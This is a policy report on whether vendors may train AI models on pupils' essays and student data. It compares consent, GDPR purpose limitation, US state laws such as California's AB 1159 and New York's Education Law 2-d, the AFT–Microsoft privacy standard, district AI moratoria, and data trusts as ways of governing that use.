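European law may soon become more permissive. Rudl reports in *Mehr KI-Training, weniger Datenschutz* (2026) that EU member states agreed a negotiating position on 21 October 2026 that would free up personal data for AI training, though it is not yet law. According to *AI* (2026), a highly critical account by the privacy campaign group noyb, the text would presume that companies have a legitimate interest in using personal data for AI, so they wouldn't have to ask for consent. People could still object in particular circumstances, but if they did so after training, the developer would face the same choice between retraining and suppression.

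### A truthful consent form

The EDPB suggests some safeguards that go beyond what the law requires. Companies could let people opt out unconditionally before training begins, and give them a way to report that a model has reproduced their data. If the vendor of the feedback tool offered both and trained a new version every summer, it could honestly tell pupils something like this:

> We would like to use your essays to train the model that writes comments in this tool. If you say no, we will leave your essays out, and you will get the same comments. You can change your mind at any time before training starts on 1 July. If you change your mind later, we will delete our copies of your essays within 30 days and leave them out of next summer's version. We will stop using this summer's version by 31 August next year. Until then, it might repeat something you wrote. If you tell us when this happens,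 we will try to block it. Whatever you choose, the tool may still guess things about you, such as your likely grade, from patterns in other pupils' essays.

The vendor can keep these promises only if the model stays on its own servers and each version starts from a general model that was never trained on the essays. If the vendor publishes the model or gives it to other companies, it can't recall the copies and would have to warn pupils of this before they agree. If the vendor uses differential privacy, it should give the school the value of ε for each pupil, since few twelve-year-olds could judge that value themselves.

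No vendor should promise to remove a pupil's data from a large language model on request. According to Sparks, Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' academy lets students and schools control whether their data is deleted. Microsoft can keep that promise fairly easily because the agreement also forbids nearly all training on the data.

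## Can limits on purpose do what consent cannot?

If a company doesn't train on a pupil's essay, it won't have to remove the essay from a model later. Microsoft's agreement with the teachers' academy takes this approach by restricting what the company may do, which protects families whether or not they read the notices. Such rules are a form of purpose limitation, the principle that an organisation which collects data for one stated purpose may not use it for an incompatible one. They seem well suited to schools because they can protect pupils who aren't free to refuse. How well they protect pupils depends on how they describe the purpose and whether anyone checks compliance.

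### The European test

The GDPR requires an organisation to specify its purposes when it collects personal data, and forbids later uses that are incompatible with them. A school can't get around this rule by stating a purpose broad enough to cover any use. In 2013 the EDPB's predecessor gave "improving users' experience" as an example of a purpose that is usually too vague.

To decide whether a new use is compatible, the organisation has to consider how closely the new purpose is linked to the old one and the context in which it collected the data, especially its relationship with the people concerned. It must also consider how sensitive the data is, how the new use could affect those people, and what safeguards it has, such as replacing names with codes.

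The vendor of the essay-feedback tool passes easily when it comments on essays, since that is the original purpose. Using the essays to improve the product is a mixed case. This purpose is close to the original one, and the consequences for pupils are small if the vendor removes names and keeps the essays secure. But pupils had to hand the essays in, and some essays describe an illness or a parent's arrest. A regulator could reasonably let the vendor improve the tool the school is using but not develop a different product. Training a general-purpose chatbot on the essays does badly on almost every point, because it has no real link to marking, pupils had no choice about handing in their work, and the finished model might repeat a passage to a stranger.

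The European rule has two exceptions. The first allows an organisation to use data for an incompatible purpose if the person consents, so the rule still depends on consent in the cases where the limit matters most. This exception is narrow in schools, because consent must be freely given, and the Swedish regulator didn't think pupils in Skellefteå could give it freely. The second exception is for research. The GDPR treats scientific research as compatible with the original purpose, given suitable safeguards, and under its recitals, research includes privately funded work and technological development. A vendor might describe fine-tuning as research, though it would have trouble doing so for a routine product update.

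### Why the setting matters

The philosopher Helen Nissenbaum, who co-wrote the argument about the tyranny of the minority, has a theory of why purpose should matter, which she calls contextual integrity. She set it out in a 2004 article and in her book *Privacy in Context* (2010). On her account, privacy means that information flows according to the norms of the setting it came from, not that it is secret or under personal control. A patient expects her doctor to describe her symptoms to a specialist but not to her employer, although the information is the same.

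Nissenbaum describes a flow of information by five features: the person it is about, the sender, the recipient, the type of information, and the terms on which it passes, which she calls the transmission principle. Consent is one such principle, as are confidentiality and legal duty, such as a teacher's duty to report signs of abuse. A flow can therefore be proper without consent, and it can be improper even when someone has clicked "I Agree".

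When a pupil hands in an essay, she and her teacher understand that the teacher will read it to mark it and help her write better. The feedback tool's vendor also receives the essay, but if it only returns comments, it is working on the teacher's terms, so service use fits the setting fairly well. In product improvement, the vendor keeps the essay after marking, its engineers may read it, and the benefit goes partly to other pupils. If the essay trains a chatbot, the recipients could include anyone who types the right question, and the terms no longer have anything to do with school.

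For Nissenbaum, a departure from existing norms creates a presumption against the new practice, which its defenders can rebut by showing that it serves the aims of the setting better than the old one did. The vendor might be able to show this for product improvement, because better comments may teach later pupils to write. But the practice could also damage the teaching of writing. A pupil who knows that a company will keep her essay may write about her holidays instead of her father's prison sentence. A chatbot developer can point to much less benefit for pupils to weigh against that harm.

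The theory's weakness is that people disagree about norms, and norms change. If every vendor trained on essays for ten years, pupils would come to expect it. Nissenbaum's second step helps, because whether the training helps pupils learn doesn't depend on what they have got used to. But someone still has to judge whether it helps them, and the theory doesn't specify who.

### California's list of forbidden uses

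American state laws leave part of the answer to legislatures. The best-known, California's Student Online Personal Information Protection Act (SOPIPA), passed with no votes against it. The governor approved the bill, California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1177* (2014), on 29 September, five months after inBloom announced its closure. Dozens of states have since followed California's example, according to Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Governor signs PRC-Sponsored AB 1159 into law* (2026).

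SOPIPA binds vendors directly, whereas FERPA mostly binds schools. A vendor may not use what it learns about students to target advertising, build profiles of them for non-school purposes, or sell their information. It may disclose the information only in listed circumstances, which don't include parental consent. The main difference from the European rule is that parents can't waive the protection by signing a school's form.

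Until 2026 SOPIPA didn't mention AI. The earlier text, in Counsel Stack's *§ 22584*, let vendors use pupils' information for "maintaining, developing, supporting, improving, or diagnosing" their own service. It also left a gap, because SOPIPA forbids only the uses it lists, whereas the GDPR forbids any use incompatible with the stated purpose. A vendor that trained its own general-purpose chatbot on pupils' essays wouldn't necessarily have used them for advertising or profiling, or sold or disclosed them.

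California closed much of this gap with AB 1159, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 10 September 2026. The law, as given in GovBuddy's *AB 1159* (2026), forbids vendors to use identifiable student information to train generative AI or to develop any AI system. It also covers more companies. SOPIPA used to apply to a product only if schools were its main users and the company had both designed and marketed it for them. Now the company need only know that schools use the product and have either designed or marketed it for that purpose. From 1 July 2027, similar rules will protect the state's 2.9 million college students.

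*Tech companies are selling kids' data* (Echelman, 2026) describes the law as a ban on using student data to train or develop AI models. This is fair, but the law's text contains two large qualifications.

The statute still contains the old clause that lets vendors improve their own service, and the clause applies to every forbidden use, including the new one. A vendor that fine-tunes its feedback model on named essays could argue that it is only improving its service. The bill's history counts against this reading. Earlier drafts, summarised in CalMatters' *AB 1159* (2026), would have allowed training that furthered a school purpose and benefited the school, but legislators removed that exception. It would be strange if they had removed a narrow permission while intending an older, wider one to allow the same training. Even so, a court may have to decide what the old clause covers.

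The law still allows vendors to improve educational products with de-identified data. The College Board, the non-profit that runs the SAT, had argued that the ban would effectively keep AI tools out of Californian classrooms. Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *AB 1159* (2026), an analysis of the bill as it stood in January, replied that companies could still train on de-identified data. The final text sets stricter conditions for this than FERPA, under which the vendor may be the only judge of its own de-identification. A vendor must let the school examine its method before using the data, and may not proceed if the school finds the method inadequate. However, the school doesn't have to examine it, and a district with thousands of applications will seldom have time to.

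Families can now sue, which they can't do under FERPA. A pupil who wins can recover her actual losses or $500 per violation, whichever is greater, and can sue on behalf of others in the same position. The change was overdue, since Privacy Rights Clearinghouse, the advocacy group that sponsored the bill, counts only one public enforcement action in the ten years before it. But a pupil can sue only if she has suffered actual damages, and it is hard to say what she has lost if her essay contributed slightly to a model. She must also give the company 60 days' notice, and an individual claim fails if the company fixes the violation in that time. It is unclear whether deleting the stored essay counts as a fix when a model has already learned from it.

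### New York and product improvement

New York's Education Law 2-d dates from the same 2014 budget that stopped inBloom, and it is stricter about product improvement than California's law. It bars schools and their contractors from selling identifiable student data or releasing it for a commercial purpose. The regulations in Justia's *New York Codes, Rules and Regulations* define commercial purposes to include using the data "to develop, improve or market products or services to students". In the memo *Commercial and Marketing*, DeCandia (2023), the state's chief privacy officer, told districts that their contracts must prohibit vendors from doing any of this.

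In New York, the vendor may comment on a pupil's essay but may not use an essay that identifies the pupil to improve the tool, whether by fine-tuning a model or redesigning a screen. The rule avoids disputes about what counts as training, but it creates disputes about what counts as improvement. If the tool keeps misreading essays by one district's pupils, fixing the fault is both an improvement and part of the service the district paid for. The law doesn't cover de-identified essays, because it protects only identifiable information from student records.

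The state has enforced the law against at least one large organisation, the College Board, which settled for a $750,000 penalty in 2024 over sharing and selling student data. Everyday compliance is harder to check. Student Privacy Matters' *Problems with the NYC Dept. of Education’s AI Guidance* alleges that teachers in New York City still assign AI products that mine pupils' information for product improvement, which the law forbids. The group, which Leonie Haimson co-founded after her campaign against inBloom, also reports that city officials refused to name the AI products they had approved, citing non-disclosure agreements with vendors. Without those names, parents can't verify the allegation.

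### A ban by contract

In September 2026, the day before Newsom signed AB 1159, the American Federation of Teachers (AFT) announced a contract that goes further than either state's law. The union, which has about 1.8 million members, said it had negotiated the contract because there were no meaningful federal or state rules on AI in schools.

The *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools* (2026) is a 31-page agreement between Microsoft and the National Academy for AI Instruction, a teacher-training academy that the union set up. The academy isn't entirely independent of the companies it is trying to bind, because according to Sparks, it came out of a five-year, $23 million partnership between the union and Anthropic, Microsoft and OpenAI.

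The ban on training is broad. A company may not use student or educator data to "train, fine-tune, update, benchmark, or otherwise improve any AI model". The Standard's definition of training includes changing a model's behaviour as well as its parameters. The ban covers data the company already holds and continues after the agreement ends. It also applies to de-identified data ("De-identification is not a loophole") and stops companies from using real student data to create synthetic data. A vendor bound by these terms couldn't strip the names from 60,000 essays and train on them, which FERPA and California's law would both allow.

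The ban has two exceptions. One is for telemetry, the de-identified technical records of how people use a product, which the Standard excludes from the protected data. A company can use telemetry to improve products but not to train generative models, profile students or infer their behaviour. For the feedback tool, a count of how often pupils abandon a screen would be telemetry, but an essay would not. Because the wording specifically forbids "generative-model training", a company might argue that it can train other kinds of model on telemetry, although the ban on inferring behaviour would rule out many of the obvious ones.

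The safety exception lets a company use identifiable data to detect and prevent harm, including suicide risk, grooming, bullying and attacks on its systems. The company may also use the data to improve a particular safety tool, but not a general model. Improving the tool is sensible, because a system that misses a suicidal message needs correcting, but it lets the company learn from some of the most private messages a pupil will ever type. The Standard limits the company to the minimum data necessary and requires it to prove that each use qualifies.

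The definition of a covered product may matter more than either exception. The Standard applies to generative AI products designed and marketed mainly for education. It excludes general-purpose software for office work, communication and search, even when a school has licensed it. Many pupils write their essays in ordinary word processors, and an AI assistant built into one might fall outside the Standard, though other contract terms could still protect the essays. The document doesn't make the boundary very clear, because its checklist of security certificates repeatedly refers to Microsoft 365, which is office software.

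The agreement lasts two years unless both sides renew it, and Microsoft can leave on 60 days' notice. A district has stronger protection once it writes the terms into its own contract, because it can then seek damages, and can end the contract over a serious breach that Microsoft fails to correct. The academy can remove Microsoft from the Standard and announce the removal, but families have neither this power nor the district's.

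Principle 7 is headed "Meaningful Consent and Transparency for Families", but it gives no one a choice about training. It requires companies to publish a plain-language guide and a list of common questions, offer webinars, and help families find out what data the companies hold. Consent appears elsewhere, in a clause on children under 13 that follows COPPA, and students can ask that a tool stop remembering them between sessions. One defence of leaving choice out of Principle 7 is that families don't need to refuse something that is prohibited anyway. The heading is still misleading, and the principle gives families no say over the safety exception or the uses of telemetry.

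The table shows how the four sets of rules treat the feedback tool when nobody has asked for consent.

| Rules | Fine-tuning the tool on identifiable essays | Fine-tuning the tool on de-identified essays | Training a general chatbot on identifiable essays |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR | Possible if compatible with the original purpose | Allowed if the essays are truly anonymous | Very hard to justify |
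| California, with AB 1159 | Forbidden, but vendors may cite the clause on improving | Allowed, subject to review if the school wants one | Forbidden |
| New York, Education Law 2-d | Forbidden | Outside the law | Forbidden |
| The Standard | Forbidden | Forbidden | Forbidden |

### Who has signed

Microsoft signed on 7 September 2026. Press reports differ from the documents on whom the terms protect. Sparks reported that the terms would apply to existing contracts from 1 November, and Gioino (2026), in *Microsoft's move in the AI school debate*, reported the company's president, Brad Smith, as saying that this would happen even if a district did nothing. But the agreement covers customers who have "opted in to the principles", and the company's fact sheet, *AI Safety & Privacy Standard for Schools*, says that from that date districts "can add them" to new or existing contracts. Smith may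 have been describing how the company intends to behave, so a district that wants enforceable terms should still ask for them in writing.

Anthropic followed on 10 November with its own binding agreement. *Anthropic enters student AI privacy agreement with teachers unions* (Modan, 2026) describes it as aligned with the Standard and reports that it applies to the company's existing contracts with districts. The agreement restricts student and educator information to authorised educational purposes and lets schools decide how long the company keeps that information. OpenAI was still negotiating in September.

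A contract like this depends on the company's willingness to sign. Large AI developers gain trust by promising not to train on school data, and they have plenty of other text to train on. A small company whose only product is a feedback tool has more to lose by signing, and the Standard does not oblige it to join. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse cited the big companies' existing promises in arguing for AB 1159, since a statute would hold every vendor in the state to them and stop companies from withdrawing them. The union's president, Randi Weingarten, also hopes to see the safeguards "embedded in law".

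### Two cities pause the tools themselves

New York City and Los Angeles, the two largest school districts in the United States, went further on 2 September 2026 by restricting pupils' use of generative AI. Any tutoring conversations these restrictions prevent cannot be used to train AI systems.

New York's one-year AI moratorium covers nearly 600,000 children, from classes for two-year-olds to eighth grade. *NYC's DOE AI Ban* (Hidalgo, 2026) lists exemptions for assistive technology, pupils learning English, computer science and some assessments. High schools may try five vetted tools with at most 50,000 students. The city has blocked ChatGPT, Claude and similar services in every grade, and it has discontinued more than 38 classroom programs or had their AI features switched off. *America's Two Largest School Districts Impose AI Moratoriums* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) reports that Los Angeles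 also imposed a one-year ban, on generative AI on district devices, for all of its roughly 378,000 students.

Privacy was one reason for the moratoria but probably not the main one. The parents and teachers whom Mills Rodrigo quotes worry more about what chatbots do to children, especially to teenagers who use them as free therapy. In April more than 250 experts and organisations had called for a five-year pause. Parabola Center's *Student-First AI Policy*, a model policy that builds on their statement, puts cognitive and emotional harm first, then privacy and equity. Gioino gives more weight to data, counting its use for training among the major reasons for the April statement.

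New York's history also suggests that a ban on training wouldn't have satisfied the campaigners. In March New York City Public Schools (2026) announced guidance on AI that included policies on student privacy and data security. According to Digital Government Hub's summary, *NYC Public Schools Guidance on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), the guidance banned companies from ever using student data to train commercial models. Parents fought the guidance anyway, because it let teachers decide about most uses of AI in class, and the city withdrew it. Michael Mulgrew, who leads the city's teachers' union, called student privacy "a grave concern" and helped to announce the Standard, but he still supports the moratorium.

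A moratorium protects against training more strongly than a limit on purpose does, but with more gaps. It stops pupils from producing new prompts and conversations at school. It doesn't make vendors delete the essays they already have, and ordinary school software still collects grades and clicks. New York's teachers may still use AI to plan lessons and write messages, and a message about a pupil contains student data. The Los Angeles rule covers the district's devices, so a pupil can do her homework with a chatbot on her own phone, where the consumer terms apply. Pupils also lose the service, which is a serious drawback if the only worry is what happens to the data afterwards. And districts can change their minds. New York and Los Angeles had both banned ChatGPT by January 2023, but within months New York was ready to embrace it and Los Angeles was considering a looser policy.

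### What a flat ban gives up

A rule that consent cannot waive also binds people who would gladly consent. The College Board objected that AB 1159 would take away "the ability for adult learners to exercise consent over their own data". The College Board has an interest here, since it licenses student data to colleges for recruitment, but the objection deserves an answer. A nineteen-year-old can vote and join the army, and it seems patronising to tell her she may not give her essays to an AI company.

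Supporters reply that most students never make such a choice. Privacy Rights Clearinghouse's *Privacy for every student* argues that students who can't take a course without a certain product have no "real choice" about the data it gathers. The Assembly's higher education committee similarly said that consent to use a tool isn't consent to whatever else the company might do with the data.

California's law also leaves willing students a way to take part. They can still download their own work and, as the privacy committee notes in its analysis, send their information to anyone they like. A student could finish her course, export her essays and give them to a developer whose project she supports. Nobody would be marking her work by then, so her consent would mean far more than a click while submitting homework. Few students will go to the trouble, and those who do won't be typical, so a developer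 would get a small, biased collection.

That is a drawback for educational models, as Polygence's experience with real tutoring sessions suggests. The Standard allows companies to train on wholly synthetic data if they made it without any real student data. Google's LearnLM team had some success with synthetic dialogues, so this option has some value. But a model trained on few real mistakes by ten-year-olds won't generate very realistic ones. Companies can also recruit and pay families outside school, who have time to think about whether to take part. Vendors would save money by using pupils' essays instead, but that is a poor reason for schools to supply them.

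The ban is most awkward for tests of bias. The Standard requires companies to check that their products work fairly for different groups of students, but forbids them to benchmark any model on student data. California has a similar problem because its definition of training a generative system includes testing and validating it. A vendor that runs named essays through its tool to see whether it marks down pupils with dyslexia might therefore be breaking the law. Synthetic essays are a weak substitute. A model imitating dyslexic pupils will include the errors it already associates with dyslexia, so the test will miss any others.

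Properly authorised research is a better solution. California lets vendors disclose identifiable information for legitimate research directed by a school district or the state education department. The ban on training binds vendors and those who work for them, so a university team that a district asks to test the tool should be free to use real essays. The Standard requires each company to pay, within twelve months, for an independent study of how AI products perform for different groups of students. The academy or an academic institution chooses the researchers, who control the methods and publication. They may use licensed datasets and authorised studies, but the company can't give them its customers' data for the study. This is slower than letting the vendor test its own product, but the results should be more believable.

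The last objection is that nobody outside a company can easily tell improvement from training. Suppose an engineer reads fifty essays that the feedback tool handled badly, then rewrites the tool's standing instructions to its language model. The school would see only that the comments had improved. The new instructions change none of the model's parameters, but the Standard would still forbid this because the engineer used student data to alter the model's behaviour. New York's rule would forbid it as product improvement if the essays were identifiable. In California, the vendor would probably cite the clause on improving its service.

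This difficulty counts in favour of a broad ban. Under a narrow rule, an inspector has to work out why the engineer had the essays and what she did with them. Under a broad ban, which lets the vendor use essays only to provide the service, with an exception for safety, the inspector usually only has to find out whether the essays reached the development team. Even a broad ban depends on inspection, though. The Standard requires outside audits, but Microsoft doesn't yet have the certificate that deals specifically with managing AI, and aims to get it by the end of 2027, almost sixteen months into a two-year agreement. A senior officer must also confirm in writing each year that the company hasn't trained on protected data, but only if the academy asks. The academy's checklist includes collecting this statement every year, and a district that adopts the Standard would be wise to put the same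 requirement in its own contract.

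## Could a data trust or another collective body decide for students?

A complete ban on training also stops projects that families might welcome, while consent leaves each family to judge a company's request alone. A data trust would give the decision to trustees, who manage data, or rights over it, and have a duty to act for the people it concerns. They could examine a company's request carefully, negotiate the terms and check afterwards what the company did. Several groups have designed or piloted data trusts, mostly outside education, but none is known to have governed AI training on student data.

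### Pooling rights instead of data

The trust began as a way of looking after land. According to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Exploring legal mechanisms for data stewardship* (2021), English landowners leaving on crusade transferred their estates to someone who would run them while they were away. Crusaders who came home often had to fight the caretaker for their land, and the Courts of Chancery took their side. These disputes led to the distinction between a trustee, who controls an asset, and a beneficiary, whose interests the trustee must serve in using it.

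*Bottom-up data Trusts* (2019), by Delacroix, a legal scholar, and Lawrence, a machine-learning researcher, proposed applying the legal trust to personal data. People would place their rights over data in trust, and the data could stay where it was. Under the GDPR these rights include getting a copy of one's data, moving it to another service and, in some circumstances, having it erased. The people who set up the trust would usually also be its beneficiaries. Hardly anyone exercises these rights alone. The paper cites a study in which some large organisations had never received a request for a copy, although the right had existed for more than fifteen years. Organisations would find it much harder to ignore a trustee exercising the rights of 10,000 pupils than a single pupil making a request.

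The GDPR lets people authorise a non-profit to complain on their behalf, but Delacroix and Lawrence thought that a trustee would need new legislation to exercise people's rights to copy, move and erase their data. The Ada Lovelace Institute describes a workaround in which the person keeps her right but declares that she holds it for the trustee, who gets the benefit of it and must use it as the trust's terms require. It is unclear whether a court would accept such a declaration from a twelve-year-old or her parent.

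These rights also leave some things out. A student could take her homework and test answers to another service, but a model's conclusions about how she learns best might count as the company's intellectual property. Trustees could at least argue with the company about which information the rights cover.

### What loyalty requires

A trustee owes a fiduciary duty, which is stricter than the ordinary duty to take reasonable care. She may receive a fee, but she can't profit from the trust or let her own interests conflict with those of the beneficiaries. If they accuse her of selling access too cheaply, she has to show that she acted loyally, and a court can enforce the trust.

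Delacroix and Lawrence reject the legal scholar Jack Balkin's proposal that online companies should accept fiduciary duties towards their users, because a company that makes money from data also has to please its shareholders. They compare such a company to a doctor who earns a commission on the drugs she prescribes.

A school can have a conflict of interest too, though it seems a better candidate because it has no shareholders and Prinsloo and Slade think universities already have a fiduciary duty to students. Suppose the vendor of the essay-feedback tool offers the district a 20% discount in return for training rights. The district might accept in good conscience, since it has a budget to balance and could spend the savings on pupils, but it would also be using the pupils' essays to reduce its own bill. Independent trustees could refuse the discount without having to find the money elsewhere.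 A school should act loyally towards its pupils anyway, but that duty is a weak safeguard when the same officials negotiate the price and approve the training.

### Cooperatives and looser kinds of trust

The members of a data cooperative own and run it, each with an equal stake and an equal say. The Ada Lovelace Institute notes that cooperatives already exist, whereas data trusts still need testing. The two can work similarly in practice, because a trust's terms can oblige its trustees to keep consulting the beneficiaries.

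In *Call for a new data governance structure for datafied childhood*, Zhao prefers a trust to a cooperative for British state schools. She argues that cooperatives require families to know a lot about data and would overburden busy parents. That is plausible for primary schools, but university students are adults who already run their own unions, so a cooperative might suit them.

Some organisations use "data trust" for arrangements with no obvious trustee. The Open Data Institute, a British non-profit, first defined a data trust as a legal structure for "independent stewardship of data". Its *Data trusts in 2020* explains that it later added the word "fiduciary". In California, UC Santa Cruz's *Silicon Valley Regional Data Trust* describes the trust as a "place-based research alliance" of the university, three county education offices, their 66 school districts, and local health and probation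 agencies. Its data hub works with 29 districts serving more than 258,000 students, according to CSBA's *Santa Clara COE*. These partners are institutions, and a parent can't tell from the name "data trust" whether anyone owes her child undivided loyalty.

The teachers' union that negotiated with Microsoft was bargaining collectively too, but pupils don't belong to the union and can't vote out its leaders.

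### A trust for the essay district

The Ada Lovelace Institute describes an imaginary school, Greenfields High, whose learning platform records pupils' progress. Data Smart Schools' *Data trusts* (2021) summarises the plan, in which several schools pool their platform data and form a board, one of whose members becomes the trustee. The trustee keeps families informed and negotiates the terms on which the platform company might buy data to improve its products. The trust could even sell data to commercial brokers. Under this plan, schools gain power over the company, but families have little say in what the schools do.

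The district with the essay-feedback tool could do better, though its trust would first need legal rights to hold. American pupils have no general right to make a vendor erase their essays, but the district has a contract with the vendor, and trustees can hold contractual rights. The contract could bar the vendor from using essays for anything beyond the service without the trust's written permission, and the district could give the trustees the right to enforce that clause for the pupils.

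Nine trustees would be enough to run a data trust. Parents might elect four of them, and older pupils might choose two recent school leavers. Teachers would elect one, and these seven would appoint a privacy lawyer and a machine-learning specialist. Nobody who works for the vendor or handles the district's purchasing could serve. Current pupils would sit on a separate panel, because trustees can be personally liable for their mistakes. The trustees would have to consult the panel and answer its objections in writing.

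The trust's founding document would limit what the trustees could license. They would have no say over service use, which the district already controls. They could license de-identified essays for improving the feedback tool, but not for training a general-purpose chatbot. That limit would fit what families seem to want. Connected by Data's *What do public attitudes to AI in education teach us about technology* (2024) found that parents and pupils generally accepted companies using pupils' data to develop educational tools, but not tools for other purposes. The trust also couldn't replace a signature that FERPA or COPPA requires from a parent, or permit anything that state law forbids.

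Suppose the vendor asks to fine-tune its model on all 60,000 essays from one year. It would have to state which model it will train, who could buy that model, how long it will keep the essays and what it has tried without them. Two trustees and an outside specialist would then read a sample of the de-identified essays, looking for passages that could still identify a student, like the one about the father who ran the only bakery in town. They shouldn't see the originals, because under FERPA the trust would probably need school official status to do so. The district would then directly control how the trust used the records, which would weaken the trust's independence.

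Families and the pupils' panel would have a month to comment. A discussion might make them more cautious, as it did in Longin's experiment, and the trustees should expect that.

The trustees might grant part of the request. If two of the six assignments asked pupils to write about their own lives, leaving those out would reduce the collection to 40,000 essays. If the families of 500 pupils objected, removing those pupils' essays would leave 38,000. The licence would cover one version of the model, which the vendor would keep on its own servers and retire after a year. The vendor would also have to test whether the model reproduces essays and let an auditor inspect its training records. The trustees would publish their reasons, including those of any trustee who voted against the licence.

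At $1 an essay, the licence would bring in $38,000, or $3.80 for each of the district's 10,000 pupils. That probably wouldn't pay for one full-time specialist. The trust still shouldn't depend on licence fees, because trustees who need the income will find it hard to refuse a licence. The district should pay the trust a fixed amount every year, whatever the trust decides, and the fees should go into a separate fund for something pupils choose, such as library books or school trips. Paying families individually would put more pressure on the poorest ones to agree.

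A family could leave at any time without giving a reason. The vendor would keep commenting on the pupil's work but exclude her essays from all later versions of the model. Leaving must never return her to the vendor's ordinary terms, or the pupils who objected most would have the least protection.

Delacroix and Lawrence instead want many competing trusts with different aims, so that one person could choose a trust that supports research, another could choose one that minimizes risk, and either could switch later. For this to work, trusts must be easy to set up, data must be secure, and people must be able to move and erase it. But a trust's bargaining power comes from its size, and five trusts with 2,000 pupils each would have much less than one with 10,000. One trust that let families choose between no training, research only, and product improvement would suit a district better.

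### What the pilots found

The Open Data Institute ran three short data trust pilots that ended in March 2019. According to WILDLABS, they dealt with illegal wildlife trade, food waste and public services in the London borough of Greenwich. UKAuthority's *ODI says data trust pilots highlight potential* reports that the institute found a lot of interest from organisations and thought that trustees' legally binding duties could build public trust. The institute also warned that a data trust must make timely decisions while remaining accountable to its users. A school district's trust would face this difficulty if its panel met once a term and a vendor wanted an answer within days.

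In 2022 another British programme, the Data Trusts Initiative, announced three more pilots. The University of Cambridge's *How can we… use AI to support clinical decision-making in intensive care?* (2023) lists them as a trust for the fishing town of Brixham, one for a study of Scottish babies and one for family doctors' records.

Before the doctors' pilot, England's health service announced in May 2021 that it would collect coded patient records for research unless patients opted out. More than a million did so within a month, and the health service delayed the programme. In *Unlocking the promise of UK health data*, Redhead, Bowden and colleagues (2024) investigated why patients had opted out. They surveyed 184 patients and 86 doctors, interviewed 18 people and held online focus groups with 22.

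People were generally willing to share their records for research that helped the health service, but they disliked private companies profiting. They wanted some control, and a means of redress if something went wrong. They mostly liked the idea of a data trust, though the focus groups worried that it might have "a compliant board of trustees". The focus groups included many people with a professional or personal interest in healthcare, so their views may not be typical. The team never intended to set up a working trust, so the study is useful for designing one but can't show whether trustees would make good decisions or whether the million people would have come back.

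Redhead and colleagues recommend a charity whose voting members could elect and remove trustees, with committees to approve researchers and perhaps charge companies more. The district could copy most of this but should be careful about whom the trustees serve. The charity's beneficiaries would be the general public, including people whose records it didn't hold. Trustees of a similar charity for schools could properly license pupils' essays because an AI tool improved with them would help children elsewhere, even if it did nothing for the pupils who wrote them. Pupils who expected the trustees to act only for them might feel cheated. The founding document should name the district's pupils as the beneficiaries and list any wider aims separately, so that families can see them before the first licence is granted.

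The Scottish pilot is the most relevant to children's data. The University of Warwick's *Born In Scotland Data Trust* describes a partnership with a study following babies born in the 2020s and with a charity for young people's health. Bell (2025), in *Data Trusts for Health Research*, includes among the project's themes how to involve children in governance and whether trusteeship should become a profession. Both matter for schools. A child enrolled as a baby may have strong views by fifteen, and few districts have nine people with the time and knowledge to supervise a software company.

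Zhao called for a pilot with educational technology companies in 2022, and there is no sign that one followed.

### Training a model without taking the data

Even if trustees approve a project, they might not want the vendor or a university team to take a copy of the essays. A secure research facility removes the need for a copy by running the analyst's program where the essays are stored.

The largest new example in education is SafeInsights, led from Rice University in Texas. The US National Science Foundation is giving it $90 million over five years, according to EdSurge's *This $90M education research project is banking on data privacy* (2024). Its partners include Khan Academy and the homework platform ASSISTments. A researcher writes her analysis code using synthetic data and submits it to the organisation that holds the real records. Staff there run the code inside a protected system,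 and she receives only approved, aggregated results, in which each group must typically include at least 10 to 20 students. SafeInsights also usually requires an ethics board's approval.

In December 2025 researchers could use SafeInsights to study existing data, for example by building early-warning models, but they couldn't run experiments or combine data from several platforms. The Federation of American Scientists' *Privacy-Preserving Research Models Essential for Large Scale Education R&D Infrastructure* names the US Census Bureau's research data centres and a North Carolina centre for education records as similar systems.

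An early-warning model fits this arrangement well. If it has four weights, for log-ins, missed assignments, attendance and grades, a reviewer can read them all and check how many students they came from. A language model is much harder to release safely. The facility's staff could run its training code too, but a reviewer can't tell by looking at the resulting billions of parameters whether the model has memorised somebody's essay. DARE UK, a British programme for research on sensitive data, says the potential for attackers to identify people through trained models "remains largely unknown". It has funded work on tools to help staff check such outputs.

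The facility would have three options. It could keep the model inside and release only its test scores, which would be enough for a researcher asking whether real essays improve feedback. It could let approved users send the model questions and filter its answers before they see them, though the filter may miss a passage from a student's essay. If the developer needed the model itself, the facility could train it with differential privacy, try to extract essays from it, and release it only if those attempts failed, which would reduce the risk of disclosure but not remove it. Releasing only test scores is the safest option, but it is mostly useful for research, because a vendor that wants a product to sell needs one of the other two.

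A facility of this kind also doesn't settle whether the training should happen. At SafeInsights, the organisations that hold the data review the code and the results, and families have no vote. A trust could decide which projects to allow and require them to use the facility.

### Captive to the trust too

If every pupil in the district belongs to the trust automatically, she is bound by the trustees' decisions as well as the school's. Delacroix and Lawrence considered automatic enrolment because otherwise only people who already know about data would join. They compare it to enrolling workers in a pension, but advise great caution, with frequent reminders and a very easy way to leave. An opt-in trust would be weak because, if pupils joined at the 4.9% rate of agreement in the Michigan study, it would represent only 490 of the district's pupils.

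Automatic membership in a data trust doesn't harm a pupil as long as the trustees refuse every request. Once they approve one, her essays are used to train a model unless somebody objects, so the trust is an opt-out system, although more careful people run it. That seems acceptable for improving the tool she uses, if the essays are properly de-identified and her family can refuse without penalty. It wouldn't justify training a chatbot, because nobody should treat a pupil's silence as agreement to give her work to a company, even if elected trustees have approved it.

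American districts already have elected school boards, and voters can remove a board that makes a bad deal, as they did in Jefferson County. But a board answers to taxpayers as well as pupils and has to pay for the software, and voters also judge it on other issues, such as buses and football. The trustees of a data trust would have one job, and a parent could take them to court for disloyalty even if most other parents didn't care.

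Elections won't keep the trustees honest if hardly anyone votes. If each pupil had one vote and turnout matched the 6.8% response rate to Michigan's email, 341 votes would be a majority. Either a vendor's supporters or campaigners against all AI in schools could gather that many. Fixed terms and appointed specialists would help, though the specialists might hope for work in the industry. Lack of money is a more ordinary danger, because a trust that can't pay for an audit has to rely on what the vendor tells it, and a district short of money can cut the trust's budget after an unwelcome decision. A trust would be safer if several districts shared it and committed its funding years in advance.

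### Are the records the pupil's to give?

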